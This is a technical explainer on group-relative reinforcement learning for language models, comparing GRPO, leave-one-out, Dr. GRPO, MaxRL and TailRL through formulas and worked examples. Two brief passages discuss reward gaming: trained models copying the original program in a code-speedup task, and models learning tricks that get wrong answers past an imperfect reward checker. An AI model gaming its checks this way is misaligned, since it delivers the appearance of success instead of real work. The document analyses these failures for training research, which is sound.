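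The training run in *DeepSeekMath* made one update per batch, so the ratios were all 1 and clipping had no effect. Apart from the KL term, each update was a weighted-likelihood step with weight $\hat A_i/|y_i|$. With 64 responses per question and $\beta=0.04$, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. An iterative version of the algorithm makes the current policy the new reference at the start of each round, the kind of reset that Huang and colleagues analysed.

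### Leave-one-out and Dr. GRPO

The leave-one-out baseline scores each response against the average of the others:

$$\hat A_i^{\mathrm{LOO}}=r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}r_j.$$

Kool and colleagues proposed the leave-one-out baseline in 2019, and *Back to Basics* applied it to language models under the name RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out). RLOO includes the KL penalty in the reward instead of adding a separate term to the loss. Lambert names this and GRPO's clipping as the main practical differences between the two methods.

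In experiments on summarisation and dialogue, RLOO earned more reward than PPO, and more than REINFORCE with a running average of all past rewards as the baseline. With two samples per prompt, it matched or beat RAFT with four. Unlike RAFT, RLOO learns from every sample.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which subtracts the group's mean reward as GRPO does, but doesn't divide by the standard deviation or the response length. In code, it divides by a constant instead of the length, such as the maximum number of tokens.

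Suppose we draw eight responses and score them 0 or 1. The weights, before GRPO divides by length, are:

| Method | One correct: correct response | One correct: each wrong response | Four correct: each correct response | Four correct: each wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +2.65 | −0.38 | +1 | −1 |
| Leave-one-out | +1 | −0.14 | +0.57 | −0.57 |
| Dr. GRPO | +0.875 | −0.125 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

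With one correct response out of eight, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.125\times0.875}=0.331$, so GRPO gives the correct response an advantage of $0.875/0.331=2.65$. (Code that uses the sample standard deviation, with $G-1$ in the denominator, gives 2.47 for the correct response and −0.35 for each wrong one.) Under leave-one-out, the correct response's baseline is 0 because the other seven all failed, and each wrong response's baseline is $1/7$.

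Within each group, all three methods give the same ratio between the weights on correct and wrong samples, and differ only in the size of those weights. Leave-one-out weights are always $8/7$ of Dr. GRPO's, while GRPO's weights are 3.02 times Dr. GRPO's in one group and 2 times in the other.

### Counting a response in its own baseline

As Lambert notes, leaving a response out of its own baseline keeps the gradient estimate exactly unbiased. The full group mean does depend on the response, but the resulting bias is only a change of scale:

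$$r_i-\bar r=\frac{G-1}{G}\,\hat A_i^{\mathrm{LOO}}.$$

Using the mean reward of all $G$ samples as the baseline multiplies every sample's leave-one-out advantage by $(G-1)/G$, so a group of eight gives exactly $7/8$ of the leave-one-out update. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* notes that the learning rate can absorb this factor. But the factor doesn't shrink a KL penalty in the loss, so the penalty is effectively $G/(G-1)$ times as strong, an increase of 14% for eight samples and 100% for two.

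### Dividing by the standard deviation

Suppose rewards are 0 or 1 and correct responses have total probability $p$. The average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ is then $\nabla p/p$ over correct responses and $-\nabla p/(1-p)$ over wrong ones. If a method's weights depend only on the rewards in the group, its average on-policy update on a prompt is therefore a multiple of $\nabla p$, the true gradient. As long as correct responses get positive weights and wrong ones get negative weights, that multiple is positive, so bias can change the size of the average update but not its direction.

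Dividing by the standard deviation passes this test. Relative to the four-in-eight group, the one-in-eight group counts about 1.5 times as much as it does under Dr. GRPO. This changes the overall objective by reweighting the prompts, but training on any one prompt still pushes its pass rate up.

With graded rewards, dividing by the group's standard deviation can change the relative weights of responses in different groups. No weight can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 2.65 for eight samples. If seven responses score 0, the eighth gets 2.65 whether its reward is 1 or 100. It also gets 2.65 if it scores 0.501 and the others score 0.500, a difference that could easily be noise in the reward model.

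### Dividing by length

Dividing by response length can change the direction of the update, even with 0-or-1 rewards, because responses with the same reward can have different lengths. In the group with one correct response out of eight, each token gets a weight of −0.0038 in a 100-token wrong answer and −0.00038 in a 1,000-token one. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* points out that this favours short responses among the correct ones and long responses among the wrong ones.

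If we ignore the standard deviation, the average update for a large group is the gradient of the mean of $(r-b)/|y|$, with $b$ fixed at the current mean reward. The policy can raise this mean by making its wrong answers longer. The baseline's contribution to the update also no longer averages to zero, because $b/|y|$ depends on the response.

This bias doesn't necessarily make responses longer overall. If length were unrelated to correctness and the model could only change all its lengths together, the bias's effects on correct and wrong answers would cancel. For the bias to increase overall length, the model has to lengthen wrong answers separately, for instance by continuing after a solution has gone wrong.

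The experiments mostly support the predicted direction, but they say less about the size of the effect:

- *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* compares GRPO and Dr. GRPO on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Responses grew under both while the reward was rising, but under GRPO they kept growing after the reward levelled off. Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong answers without losing accuracy. Since it removes both divisions at once, the comparison doesn't isolate length.
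- *R²PO* (2026) reports that 100 steps of GRPO lengthened wrong answers from 281 to 295 tokens, while correct ones stayed at 212. The test used only 100 problems, so the change could be chance.
- *RL in Name Only?* (2025) finds that a supervised method trained on both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer outputs than the same method trained on correct ones alone.
- *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compares training on only correct and only wrong responses. Removing the length division left the pattern of results unchanged.

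The bias may not be the main reason why DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained with GRPO, came to write such long responses. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reports that the model's correct answers average 4,965 characters, up from 621 for the model it started from, and its wrong answers average 8,206, up from 1,039. Both grew about eightfold, which a preference for short correct answers doesn't predict. But the trained model also solves harder problems, which need longer answers.

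Length division can also make training unstable. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports unstable GRPO training on a model whose responses to the same prompt vary widely in length, and stable training on one with less variation. Length division combined with this variation is a plausible cause of the instability, but the two models also differ in other ways.

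PPO implementations can have the same problem. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found the same division in all five open-source implementations it examined, although PPO's formula doesn't contain it. DAPO, the GRPO variant used in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group. All tokens in a group then count equally, but prompts with long responses count less.

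### Groups with equal rewards

If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the reward gradient. With 0-or-1 rewards, this happens with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the pass rate and $G$ is the number of samples in the group. For $G=8$, the probability is 92% at a pass rate of 0.01, 0.8% at 0.5 and 43% at 0.9.

He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, found that such groups made up 28–45% of the total across five model sizes. Over 245 training configurations, their share early in training explained 62% of the variation in final accuracy. The configurations differed in model size, problem difficulty and group size, all of which can affect both this share and accuracy, so the correlation doesn't show how much these groups reduce accuracy.

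DAPO drops these groups. Refilling the batch with other groups makes the average update larger but doesn't change the relative weights of the prompts, because the dropped groups had no effect on the update. This differs from the earlier example of filtering with exponentiated weights, where the dropped groups would have contributed.

He and colleagues instead add made-up "virtual" rewards when computing the group's mean and standard deviation. For example, one virtual reward of 0.1 in an all-wrong group of eight gives every response a weight of −0.35, and one of 0.5 in an all-correct group gives every response +0.35. They call this effect a bias and accept it to get a learning signal. By the test above, this bias only makes the prompt count more. Making every response in an all-wrong group less likely raises the pass rate on average, although the group provides no information about which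 responses to make more likely. In their experiments, the share of groups without signal fell to 11–18% and accuracy rose by 4–6 points.

### Is the group-relative advantage biased?

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, study 0-or-1 rewards with the plain advantage $r_i-\bar r$, and consider only groups with at least one correct and one wrong response. The bias in their title concerns those groups, so it does not contradict the result that the group mean only rescales the gradient. They state that the group mean is unbiased over all groups.

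The error in the estimated advantage is $p-\bar r$ for every response in the group. In mixed groups, the expected group mean is

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar r\mid\text{mixed}]=\frac{p-p^G}{1-p^G-(1-p)^G}.$$

The expected mean of a mixed group is above $p$ when $p<1/2$ and below it when $p>1/2$. The estimated advantages are therefore too low on average for hard prompts and too high for easy ones. With eight samples and a pass rate of 0.1, the expected group mean is 0.176, so the average error is −0.076. If $p<1/G$, every mixed group gives an estimate that is too low, because one correct response makes the group mean at least $1/G$. The average error is at most $1/G$ in magnitude, and at any fixed pass rate it shrinks exponentially as the group grows.

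Yang and colleagues also average over correct and wrong responses separately. They conclude that correct answers to hard prompts get too little weight, and that training learns too little from those prompts as a result. The numbers for a pass rate of 0.1 and eight samples suggest otherwise:

| Response | True advantage | Group mean, mixed groups only | Leave-one-out, mixed groups only |
|---|---|---|---|
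| Correct | 0.900 | 0.788 | 0.900 |
| Wrong | −0.100 | −0.168 | −0.192 |

The correct response's shortfall comes almost entirely from the factor of $7/8$ introduced by counting the response in its own baseline, and a leave-one-out baseline removes it. Looking only at mixed groups mainly affects the wrong responses, which get too large a penalty. The average update from a mixed group is $1.54\,\nabla p$, but only 57% of groups are mixed, so the average over all groups is $0.875\,\nabla p$. This factor of $0.875$ is the same at every pass rate. The theorem is correct, but using the group mean as the baseline does not by itself make training neglect hard prompts.

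The proposed correction, HA-DW, keeps a running estimate of the model's accuracy and compares each group's pass rate with it. If the pass rate is below the estimate, HA-DW increases the weights of correct responses and reduces those of wrong ones. If the pass rate is above the estimate, it does the reverse. For example, when the running estimate is 0.5 and one response in eight is correct, the correct response's weight is multiplied by 1.45 and the wrong responses' weights by 0.69, apart from a constant factor. For a prompt with a pass rate of $1/8$, this makes the average update from groups with one correct response 36% larger. A prompt with a pass rate of $7/8$ gets the same increase from groups with one wrong response, so HA-DW emphasises groups in which most responses are wrong or most are correct.

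Adding HA-DW improved average accuracy on mathematics by 0.9 to 2.9 points across three models and three group methods. With GRPO on Qwen3-4B-Base, the average rose from 46.5% to 48.7%. Replacing the running estimate with a constant threshold gave 47.8–48.1%. On one test whose problems were split by difficulty, the gain came from the hard problems. These results support giving lopsided groups more weight, but they don't show that the benefit comes from removing a bias.

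### How many samples per prompt

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, analyse how much noise the group baseline adds. They study leave-one-out advantages without the standard deviation, clipping or KL penalty, and extend part of the analysis to the full method. The gradient estimate is an average over all pairs of responses of

$$\tfrac12\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_j)\big)(r_i-r_j).$$

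Statisticians call such an average over pairs a U-statistic. A pair contributes only if its two rewards differ, so a group of eight responses has seven such pairs when one response is correct and 16 when four are correct.

Standard U-statistic theory splits the error in the gradient estimate into two uncorrelated parts. The first is the error we would have if we knew the policy's exact mean reward, and its variance shrinks as $1/G$. The second comes from estimating that mean, and its variance shrinks as $1/G^2$. If the size of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ is unrelated to the reward and the true gradient is small compared with the noise, the second variance is about $1/(G-1)$ of the first, or 14% for eight samples and 1.6% for 64. In a test with a small Qwen model on 500 arithmetic problems, the group estimate was close to the exact-mean version with eight samples and nearly indistinguishable from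 it with 32 or 64.

A larger group leaves room for fewer prompts. With $B$ prompts per update, the bound on the squared error has the form

$$\frac{c_1}{B}+\frac{c_2}{BG}+\frac{c_3}{BG^2},$$

where $c_1$ measures how much the gradient differs between prompts, $c_2$ the noise that remains even with an exact baseline, and $c_3$ the cost of estimating the baseline. If the total number of responses $BG$ is fixed, the bound is smallest at $G=\sqrt{c_3/c_1}$, whatever the total. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the best group size depends on the task and model but not on the sampling budget.

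Their evidence for this is weak. On GSM8K, groups of 32 gave the best average at every checkpoint but the first, but most differences were not statistically significant over five runs. On MATH, with one run per setting, the best size was 64 at two budgets and 128 at the largest budget, where all six sizes were within 0.9 points of each other. To link gradient error to final performance, they also assume the gradient is large whenever the policy is far from optimal, which rules out the long plateaus that Wang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues found.

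Group size also affects variety. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group has mixed rewards but contains no example of some rare kind of correct answer. If that kind has probability $\tau$, the chance is

$$(1-\tau)^G-(p-\tau)^G-(1-p)^G.$$

Suppose a sampled answer is correct with probability $p=0.5$, and is one particular rare correct answer with probability $\tau=0.02$. The probability that a group updates the policy without containing the rare answer is 48% for two samples, 84% for eight, 52% for 32 and 8% for 128. Very small groups often give no signal, and very large ones usually include the rare answer. Medium-sized groups often update the policy without it, which can shift probability towards the correct answers they did sample.

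Their experiments fit this pattern. On a set of competition problems, GRPO with groups of eight solved more problems on the first try than with groups of two, but fewer within 256 tries (pass@256), a measure that rewards variety. F-GRPO multiplies each group's advantages by $(1-\bar r)^\gamma$, for a positive setting $\gamma$, so that groups with many successes count less. With groups of eight, this raised GRPO's average pass@256 in mathematics from 64.1% to 70.3% on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, without lowering first-try accuracy.

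### Tasks with several steps

When a model takes several actions in a row, such as a series of web searches, group methods usually give every action in a run the same advantage. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) extends the leave-one-out estimator in this way. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, object that the baseline estimates the value of the starting state, $V(x_1)$, whereas the true advantage at step $h$ requires the value of the current state, $V(x_h)$. With an exact baseline, the average error is

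$$\sum_{k<h}r_k+V(x_h)-V(x_1),$$

where $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$. They warn that this bias grows with the number of steps.

The policy gradient is unbiased even though the advantage estimate is biased. Every term in the estimate's error is fixed before the model chooses its action at step $h$, so the error acts as a baseline and contributes zero to the gradient in expectation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* includes the general proof, which allows the baseline to depend on everything before the current token.

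The main drawback is noise. Suppose the first step earns 10 points or 0 at random, with equal probability. At the second step, action A earns 1 and B earns 0, and the policy picks each half the time. The average total is 5.5. A run that earns 10 and then picks B has an advantage of +4.5, and a run that earns 0 and then picks A has −4.5, so both updates favor B, the worse action. Averaged over the first step's reward, A's advantage is $+0.5$ and B's is $-0.5$, which are the correct values, but it takes many runs for the randomness to average out.

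The same limitation applies within a single text response. Mishra and colleagues point out that the token containing the key step of a solution gets the same credit as filler. A separate reward model can make credit more specific by scoring each reasoning step. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO that uses such scores. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it, so earlier scores no longer add noise. But the method subtracts the group's average step score once for every step, so more is subtracted from longer solutions. The baseline therefore depends on the response, which changes what training maximises, because an extra step now raises a solution's total only if it scores above the average.

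## How normalisation decides which prompts count

GRPO divides its advantages by the group's standard deviation, Dr. GRPO doesn't, and maximum likelihood reinforcement learning divides by the pass rate $p$. With 0-or-1 rewards and fresh samples, all three give a prompt an average update that is a positive multiple of $\nabla p$, so they differ only in how much weight each prompt gets when the model's shared parameters force a trade-off between prompts.

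### Weights and the objectives behind them

Write a prompt's average update as $w(p)\,\nabla p$. By the chain rule, this is the gradient of $h(p)$ for any function $h$ whose derivative is $w$, so the method maximises the average of $h(p)$ over prompts. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, use this to compare the common methods:

- REINFORCE follows the gradient of expected reward, which is $\nabla p$. Its weight is 1, and it maximises $p$.
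- GRPO divides that gradient by the standard deviation of the reward, which approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ in a large group. Its weight is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which integrates to $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. This leaves out clipping, division by length and the KL penalty.
- Maximum likelihood maximises $\log p$, whose gradient is $\nabla p/p$, so its weight is $1/p$.

| Method | Maximises | Weight at $p=0.01$ | At $p=0.5$ | At $p=0.99$ |
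|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, very large groups | $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | 10.05 | 2 | 10.05 |
| GRPO, groups of eight | Between the two above | 2.61 | 1.86 | 2.61 |
| Maximum likelihood | $\log p$ | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |
| Dividing by the variance | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 101 | 4 | 101 |

The row for groups of eight comes from Davis and Recht's formula for finite groups. Let $s$ be the number of correct responses among the other $G-1$, and let a response get weight $b_s$ if it is correct and $a_s$ if it is wrong. For a given $s$, the average update is $(b_s-a_s)\nabla p$, and averaging over $s$ gives

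$$w(p)=\sum_{s=0}^{G-1}(b_s-a_s)\binom{G-1}{s}p^s(1-p)^{G-1-s}.$$

For GRPO with eight samples, $b_s-a_s$ stays between 1.77 and $\sqrt7\approx2.65$. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.01 therefore counts only 1.4 times as much as one with a pass rate of 0.5, compared with five times in the large-group limit. At ordinary group sizes, GRPO is closer to REINFORCE than the arcsine formula implies. Most code also adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, which brings GRPO even closer to REINFORCE.

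Updates on prompts with pass rates near 0 or 1 are also smaller than the weights alone suggest, because $\nabla p$ shrinks there. Suppose every prompt had its own parameter, the log-odds of solving it, so that $\nabla p=p(1-p)$. At pass rates of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.99, the updates would be 0.01, 0.25 and 0.01 for REINFORCE, 0.10, 0.50 and 0.10 for large-group GRPO, and 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 for maximum likelihood. GRPO would still make its largest updates on prompts of middling difficulty, and only maximum likelihood would make them on the hardest prompts.

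Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any $h$ to the plain pass rate. A flexible enough model would eventually solve every prompt under any increasing $h$, so the choice affects only how the model gets there during training. They compare this to choosing between two standard classification losses, where the better one depends on the task.

But training usually stops well before the model solves every prompt, and then the choice of objective can matter. Suppose an update would raise one prompt's pass rate from 0.90 to 0.95 and lower another's from 0.05 to 0.02. The sum of the pass rates would rise by 0.02 and the sum of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ by 0.025, so the update would improve the objectives of both REINFORCE and large-group GRPO. The sum of the logarithms would fall by 0.86, so the update would worsen the maximum-likelihood objective.

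### Maximum likelihood from a limited number of samples

The weight $1/p$ is difficult to use directly because $p$ is unknown, and on a hard prompt a group often contains no success at all. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, which calls its method MaxRL, starts from a series for the logarithm:

$$\log p=-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

Here $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that $k$ samples all fail, which is 1 minus pass@$k$, the probability that at least one succeeds. Taking gradients,

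$$\nabla\log p=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac1k\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k.$$

REINFORCE keeps only the first term. Keeping the first $T$ terms gives the weight

$$w_T(p)=\sum_{k=1}^{T}(1-p)^{k-1}=\frac{1-(1-p)^T}{p},$$

which is 1 when $T=1$, approaches $1/p$ as $T$ grows, and never exceeds $T$.

There is no need to estimate the terms one by one. REINFORCE without a baseline sums $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ over the correct responses and divides by the number of samples, $G$. MaxRL divides by the number of correct responses, $K$, and makes no update when $K=0$. Whenever a group contains a success, the average over its correct responses has expected value $\nabla p/p$. A group contains a success with probability $1-(1-p)^G$, so the expected update is

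$$\big(1-(1-p)^G\big)\,\frac{\nabla p}{p}=w_G(p)\,\nabla p.$$

This is exactly the series cut off after $G$ terms. Drawing more samples makes the gradient estimate less noisy in both REINFORCE and MaxRL, but in MaxRL it also moves the objective from the pass rate towards the logarithm of the pass rate.

In practice MaxRL also subtracts a baseline, which makes the advantage $(r_i-\bar r)/\bar r$. This is GRPO's formula with the mean in place of the standard deviation. With one correct response out of eight, the correct one gets $+7$ and each wrong one $-1$, compared with $+2.65$ and $-0.38$ under GRPO. With four correct, both methods give $+1$ and $-1$. Because the code skips groups with no success, the baseline shortens the series by one term, to $T=G-1$. The weights on a prompt with a pass rate of 0.01 are then:

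| Method | 8 samples | 16 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 2.6 | 3.7 | 6.7 |
| MaxRL | 6.8 | 14.0 | 46.9 |

Song and colleagues found that REINFORCE and MaxRL share a target and differ only in prompt weight. Without a baseline, MaxRL's weight on that target is $1-(1-p)^G$, the chance that a group of $G$ samples contains a success. With one sample this is $p$, as in REINFORCE, and with many it approaches 1, so all solvable prompts count equally. (These weights multiply $\nabla\log p$, so they are $p$ times the weights in the tables.) The result also holds when the samples come from another model, whose successes then become the target. A small group reduces the weight of prompts that the other model rarely solves, but it doesn't change what the trained model learns to imitate on them.

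### Experiments with MaxRL

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* compares the objectives in four settings, always with fresh samples.

The first is image classification on ImageNet, where the exact likelihood is available as the usual supervised loss. The reward is 1 for naming the right class out of 1,000, so an untrained classifier almost never earns it. REINFORCE made almost no progress even with many samples per image. MaxRL improved as the number of samples grew and came close to matching supervised training.

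In the second, a transformer with about 3 million parameters learned to navigate mazes. It trained for 9,000 steps on a pool of a million mazes, with 4 to 128 samples per maze. RLOO with 128 samples did worse than MaxRL with 4, and GRPO with 128 did worse than MaxRL with 16. With 4 samples, MaxRL's weight is at most 3 on the hardest mazes and about 1 on the easiest, so a modest change in emphasis seems to have had a large effect over a long run.

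The third experiment used GSM8K's grade-school maths problems to test the effect of repeated training on a small dataset, for up to 50 passes. On a model with 360 million parameters, GRPO and RLOO reached their best single-try accuracy after about 10 passes. MaxRL improved more slowly, but overtook them after about 30 passes and was still improving at the end. GRPO and RLOO also lost much of the base model's ability to find a correct answer when given many tries, while MaxRL stayed above the base model on that measure for much of training.

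In the last setting, which is the closest to ordinary practice, Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were trained on about 50,000 mathematics problems for 1,000 steps, with 16 samples per problem. On four test sets, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO's single-try accuracy. Its pass@$k$ was higher than both GRPO's and the base model's in seven of the eight combinations of model and test set. With repeated sampling and a perfect checker, MaxRL matched GRPO's results using 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples.

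The gain in pass@$k$ is expected from the series, since MaxRL trains on pass@$k$ for many values of $k$ at once. The gain in single-try accuracy is more surprising, because REINFORCE follows the gradient of that accuracy directly. It probably arises because the model can improve later on a prompt only if its samples keep including occasional successes. Consistent with this, MaxRL found at least one correct answer for a larger share of the training problems than GRPO did, and this lead persisted as training continued.

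### Graded rewards

MaxRL needs rewards of 0 or 1. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, extend it to rewards between 0 and 1 by treating every threshold $\tau$ as a separate pass mark. Their method, TailRL, maximises

$$\int_0^1\log P(r>\tau)\,d\tau,$$

where $P(r>\tau)$ is the probability that a response's reward exceeds the threshold. Without the logarithm, the integral would be the mean reward. With it, reward levels that the policy rarely reaches count for more. The gradient is again a series, $\sum_k\frac1k\nabla\,\text{best-of-}k$, where best-of-$k$ is the expected highest reward among $k$ samples. With 0-or-1 rewards, TailRL is the same as MaxRL.

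To compute the weights, TailRL divides one unit of credit at each threshold equally among the samples that exceed it. For example, if four samples have rewards 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, the last two exceed every threshold below 0.5, so each gets $0.5\times\frac12=0.25$. Only the sample with reward 1 exceeds the thresholds between 0.5 and 1, so it gets another 0.5. The weights are 0, 0, 0.25 and 0.75, and training subtracts their mean from each.

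Methods that share a target when rewards are 0 or 1 no longer share one when rewards take more than two values. Song and colleagues show that TailRL's target is the average, over all thresholds, of the policy conditioned on exceeding the threshold. For the second sampler in the three-program example, (0.9, 0.09, 0.01), TailRL's target is (0, 0.45, 0.55), while weighting by the raw reward gives (0, 0.818, 0.182). TailRL therefore changes both how much probability moves to the best response and how much weight the prompt gets.

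Ramasubramanian and colleagues tested TailRL on four tasks:

- **Drawing a box around an object in a photograph.** The reward was the overlap with the correct box. TailRL with 16 samples per image beat GRPO and RLOO with 1,024.
- **Finding the shortest path through a maze.** The starting policies succeeded between 0.01% and about 1% of the time. All three methods did well from the better starting points, but GRPO and RLOO failed to learn reliably from the worst ones.
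- **Clicking on the right part of a screen.** TailRL and RLOO had similar single-try accuracy. TailRL needed only 8 tries with a 3-billion-parameter model, and 4 with a 7-billion one, to match RLOO's success rate over 1,024.
- **Making C++ programs run faster.** The reward was the speed-up, or zero for a program that failed a test.

The programming task shows the difference most clearly. At the start, 74.4% of the model's programs were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster than the original, and 2.1% were correct and faster. Models trained with GRPO and RLOO learned to copy the original program, which earns a safe reward of 1. Over 98% of their programs were correct, but even the best of 1,024 attempts was on average no faster than the original. The model trained with TailRL reached a mean reward of 2.92, and its best of 1,024 attempts ran 7.7 times as fast on average.

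RLOO directly optimises mean reward, yet its mean reward ended at about a third of TailRL's. It therefore failed to optimise its own objective, because copying was easy to learn and the faster programs became too rare to learn from. However, a larger share of TailRL's programs failed the tests. That is acceptable when a test suite can reject the failures, but much less so when the first answer has to work.

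### Where GRPO settles under a KL penalty

Without a penalty, all these objectives push every solvable prompt towards a pass rate of 1. A KL penalty stops the rise somewhere short of that, and normalisation affects where. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyses GRPO in large groups and without clipping, when each round solves its penalised problem exactly. The previous policy's pass rate $p_{n-1}$ fixes the mean and standard deviation of the rewards, and the new policy maximises the average advantage minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The solution is the reference policy tilted by the exponentiated advantage. Correct and wrong advantages differ by $1/\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})}$, so

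$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}=\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}{1-p_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})}}\right).$$

With the plain reward, the last factor would be $\exp(1/\beta)$. GRPO's effective temperature is therefore $\beta$ times the standard deviation, which is at most $\beta/2$. The exponent is always positive, so the pass rate after any round is above the reference's, and Mroueh proves that the same is true of any pass rate the process converges to.

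The pass rate doesn't always settle. With $\beta=5$ and a reference pass rate of 0.001, the first round raises the pass rate to 0.36 because the standard deviation is initially tiny. The second round uses the new, much larger standard deviation, so the pass rate falls back to 0.0015, and the swings continue. They occur because each round solves its optimisation problem completely. Small gradient steps would approach the balance point gradually.

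GRPO's actual penalty leads somewhere else again. Its formula, $u-\log u-1$ with $u=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta$, gives a correct estimate of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ on fresh samples. But training uses the gradient of the formula, which is $(1-u)\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. Averaged over the policy's own samples, the first part vanishes and the second becomes

$$-\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)=\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},\pi_\theta).$$

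The code measures one divergence and minimises the other. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, work out the consequence, treating each response as a single action. At a policy that training leaves unchanged, $A(y)+\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$ must be the same for every response. Averaging over the policy shows that the common value is $\beta$, so

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{1-A(y)/\beta}.$$

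The exponential has given way to a fraction. With 0-or-1 rewards and large groups, the pass rate settles where $p-p_{\mathrm{ref}}=\sqrt{p(1-p)}/\beta$. At $\beta=1$, the possible end points compare as follows:

| Reference pass rate | Exponentiated reward | GRPO with $\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, small steps | GRPO with its actual penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.027 | 0.146 | 0.510 |
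| 0.2 | 0.405 | 0.681 | 0.670 |
| 0.5 | 0.731 | Nearly 1 | 0.854 |

The actual penalty does little to hold back hard prompts. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},\pi)$ averages over the reference's responses, so making a rare success common adds little to it. Eliminating the reference's common failures adds a lot, which is why the pass rate stops short of 1. Vojnovic and Yun show that the pass rate settles at $1/(1+\beta^2)$ or above for any nonzero reference pass rate. But the final pass rate also depends on group size. With groups of two and $\beta=1$, it is the square root of the reference pass rate, so reference pass rates of 0.01, 0.2 and 0.5 lead to 0.1, 0.447 and 0.707.

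Every policy in the table keeps the correct responses in the same proportions to one another as the reference policy does. Vojnovic and Yun would recover the exponentiated target by removing the division by the standard deviation and multiplying the penalty by the importance ratio, which corrects the penalty's gradient.

These distinctions mostly disappear at the temperatures people use. *DeepSeekMath* uses $\beta=0.04$, for which the lower bound is 0.998 and the exponentiated target multiplies the odds of success by $e^{25}$. The penalty then hardly limits the final pass rate under any of the formulas, although it can still slow training.

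Mroueh's experiment also can't confirm the theory's intermediate end points, because at its temperature of $\beta=0.1$ the formula predicts a pass rate near 1 for any question the model solves even once in 50 tries. One training pass over GSM8K raised the accuracy of a Qwen model with half a billion parameters from 21% to 37.5% on the test questions. The pass rate rose quickly to near 1 on some questions, oscillated on others, and barely moved on those the original model never solved.

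### Whether hard prompts deserve the emphasis

The best weighting for a single small step depends on the measure of success. Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, studies weights of the form $p^{-\gamma}$, where $\gamma=0$ is REINFORCE, $\gamma=1$ is maximum likelihood and larger values put even more weight on hard prompts. Since bigger weights also mean bigger steps, Zheng compares them at equal step length. For average single-try accuracy, REINFORCE gives the best small step because it follows the gradient of that measure. For a measure such as pass@$k$, it is better to put more weight on hard prompts. MaxRL's gains in single-try accuracy must therefore build up over many steps, and Zheng's purely theoretical analysis doesn't cover these long-run effects.

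The main drawback is noise. At a pass rate of 0.01, 97% of the groups of eight that contain any success contain exactly one, so nearly every update on such a prompt depends on a single correct response, to which MaxRL gives a weight of 7. The stronger weighting at $\gamma=2$ gives a group with one success in eight 4.5 times MaxRL's update, and so about 20 times its variance. MaxRL limits the noise by capping a prompt's weight at the number of samples, so greater emphasis on a prompt requires more samples to support it.

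Errors in the reward check are a more serious concern, because more samples make them worse. Suppose 90% of prompts have a pass rate of 0.5 and a faultless checker. On the other 10%, the checker accepts 1% of responses, and nine in ten of those are actually wrong. The table shows how much of the total weight on accepted responses goes to wrong ones, leaving out baselines:

| Method | Weight on wrongly accepted responses |
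|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 0.2% |
| MaxRL, 8 samples | 0.8% |
| MaxRL, 64 samples | 4.5% |
| Exact maximum likelihood | 9% |

The model would learn whatever trick gets these responses past the checker, and a trick that works on many hard prompts would spread quickly. GRPO is also vulnerable to the opposite error, where the checker rejects a correct response. When the checker passes seven of eight responses, the eighth receives $-2.65$, compared with $-1$ under MaxRL. If that response was correct but oddly formatted, GRPO pushes harder against a good answer than MaxRL does.

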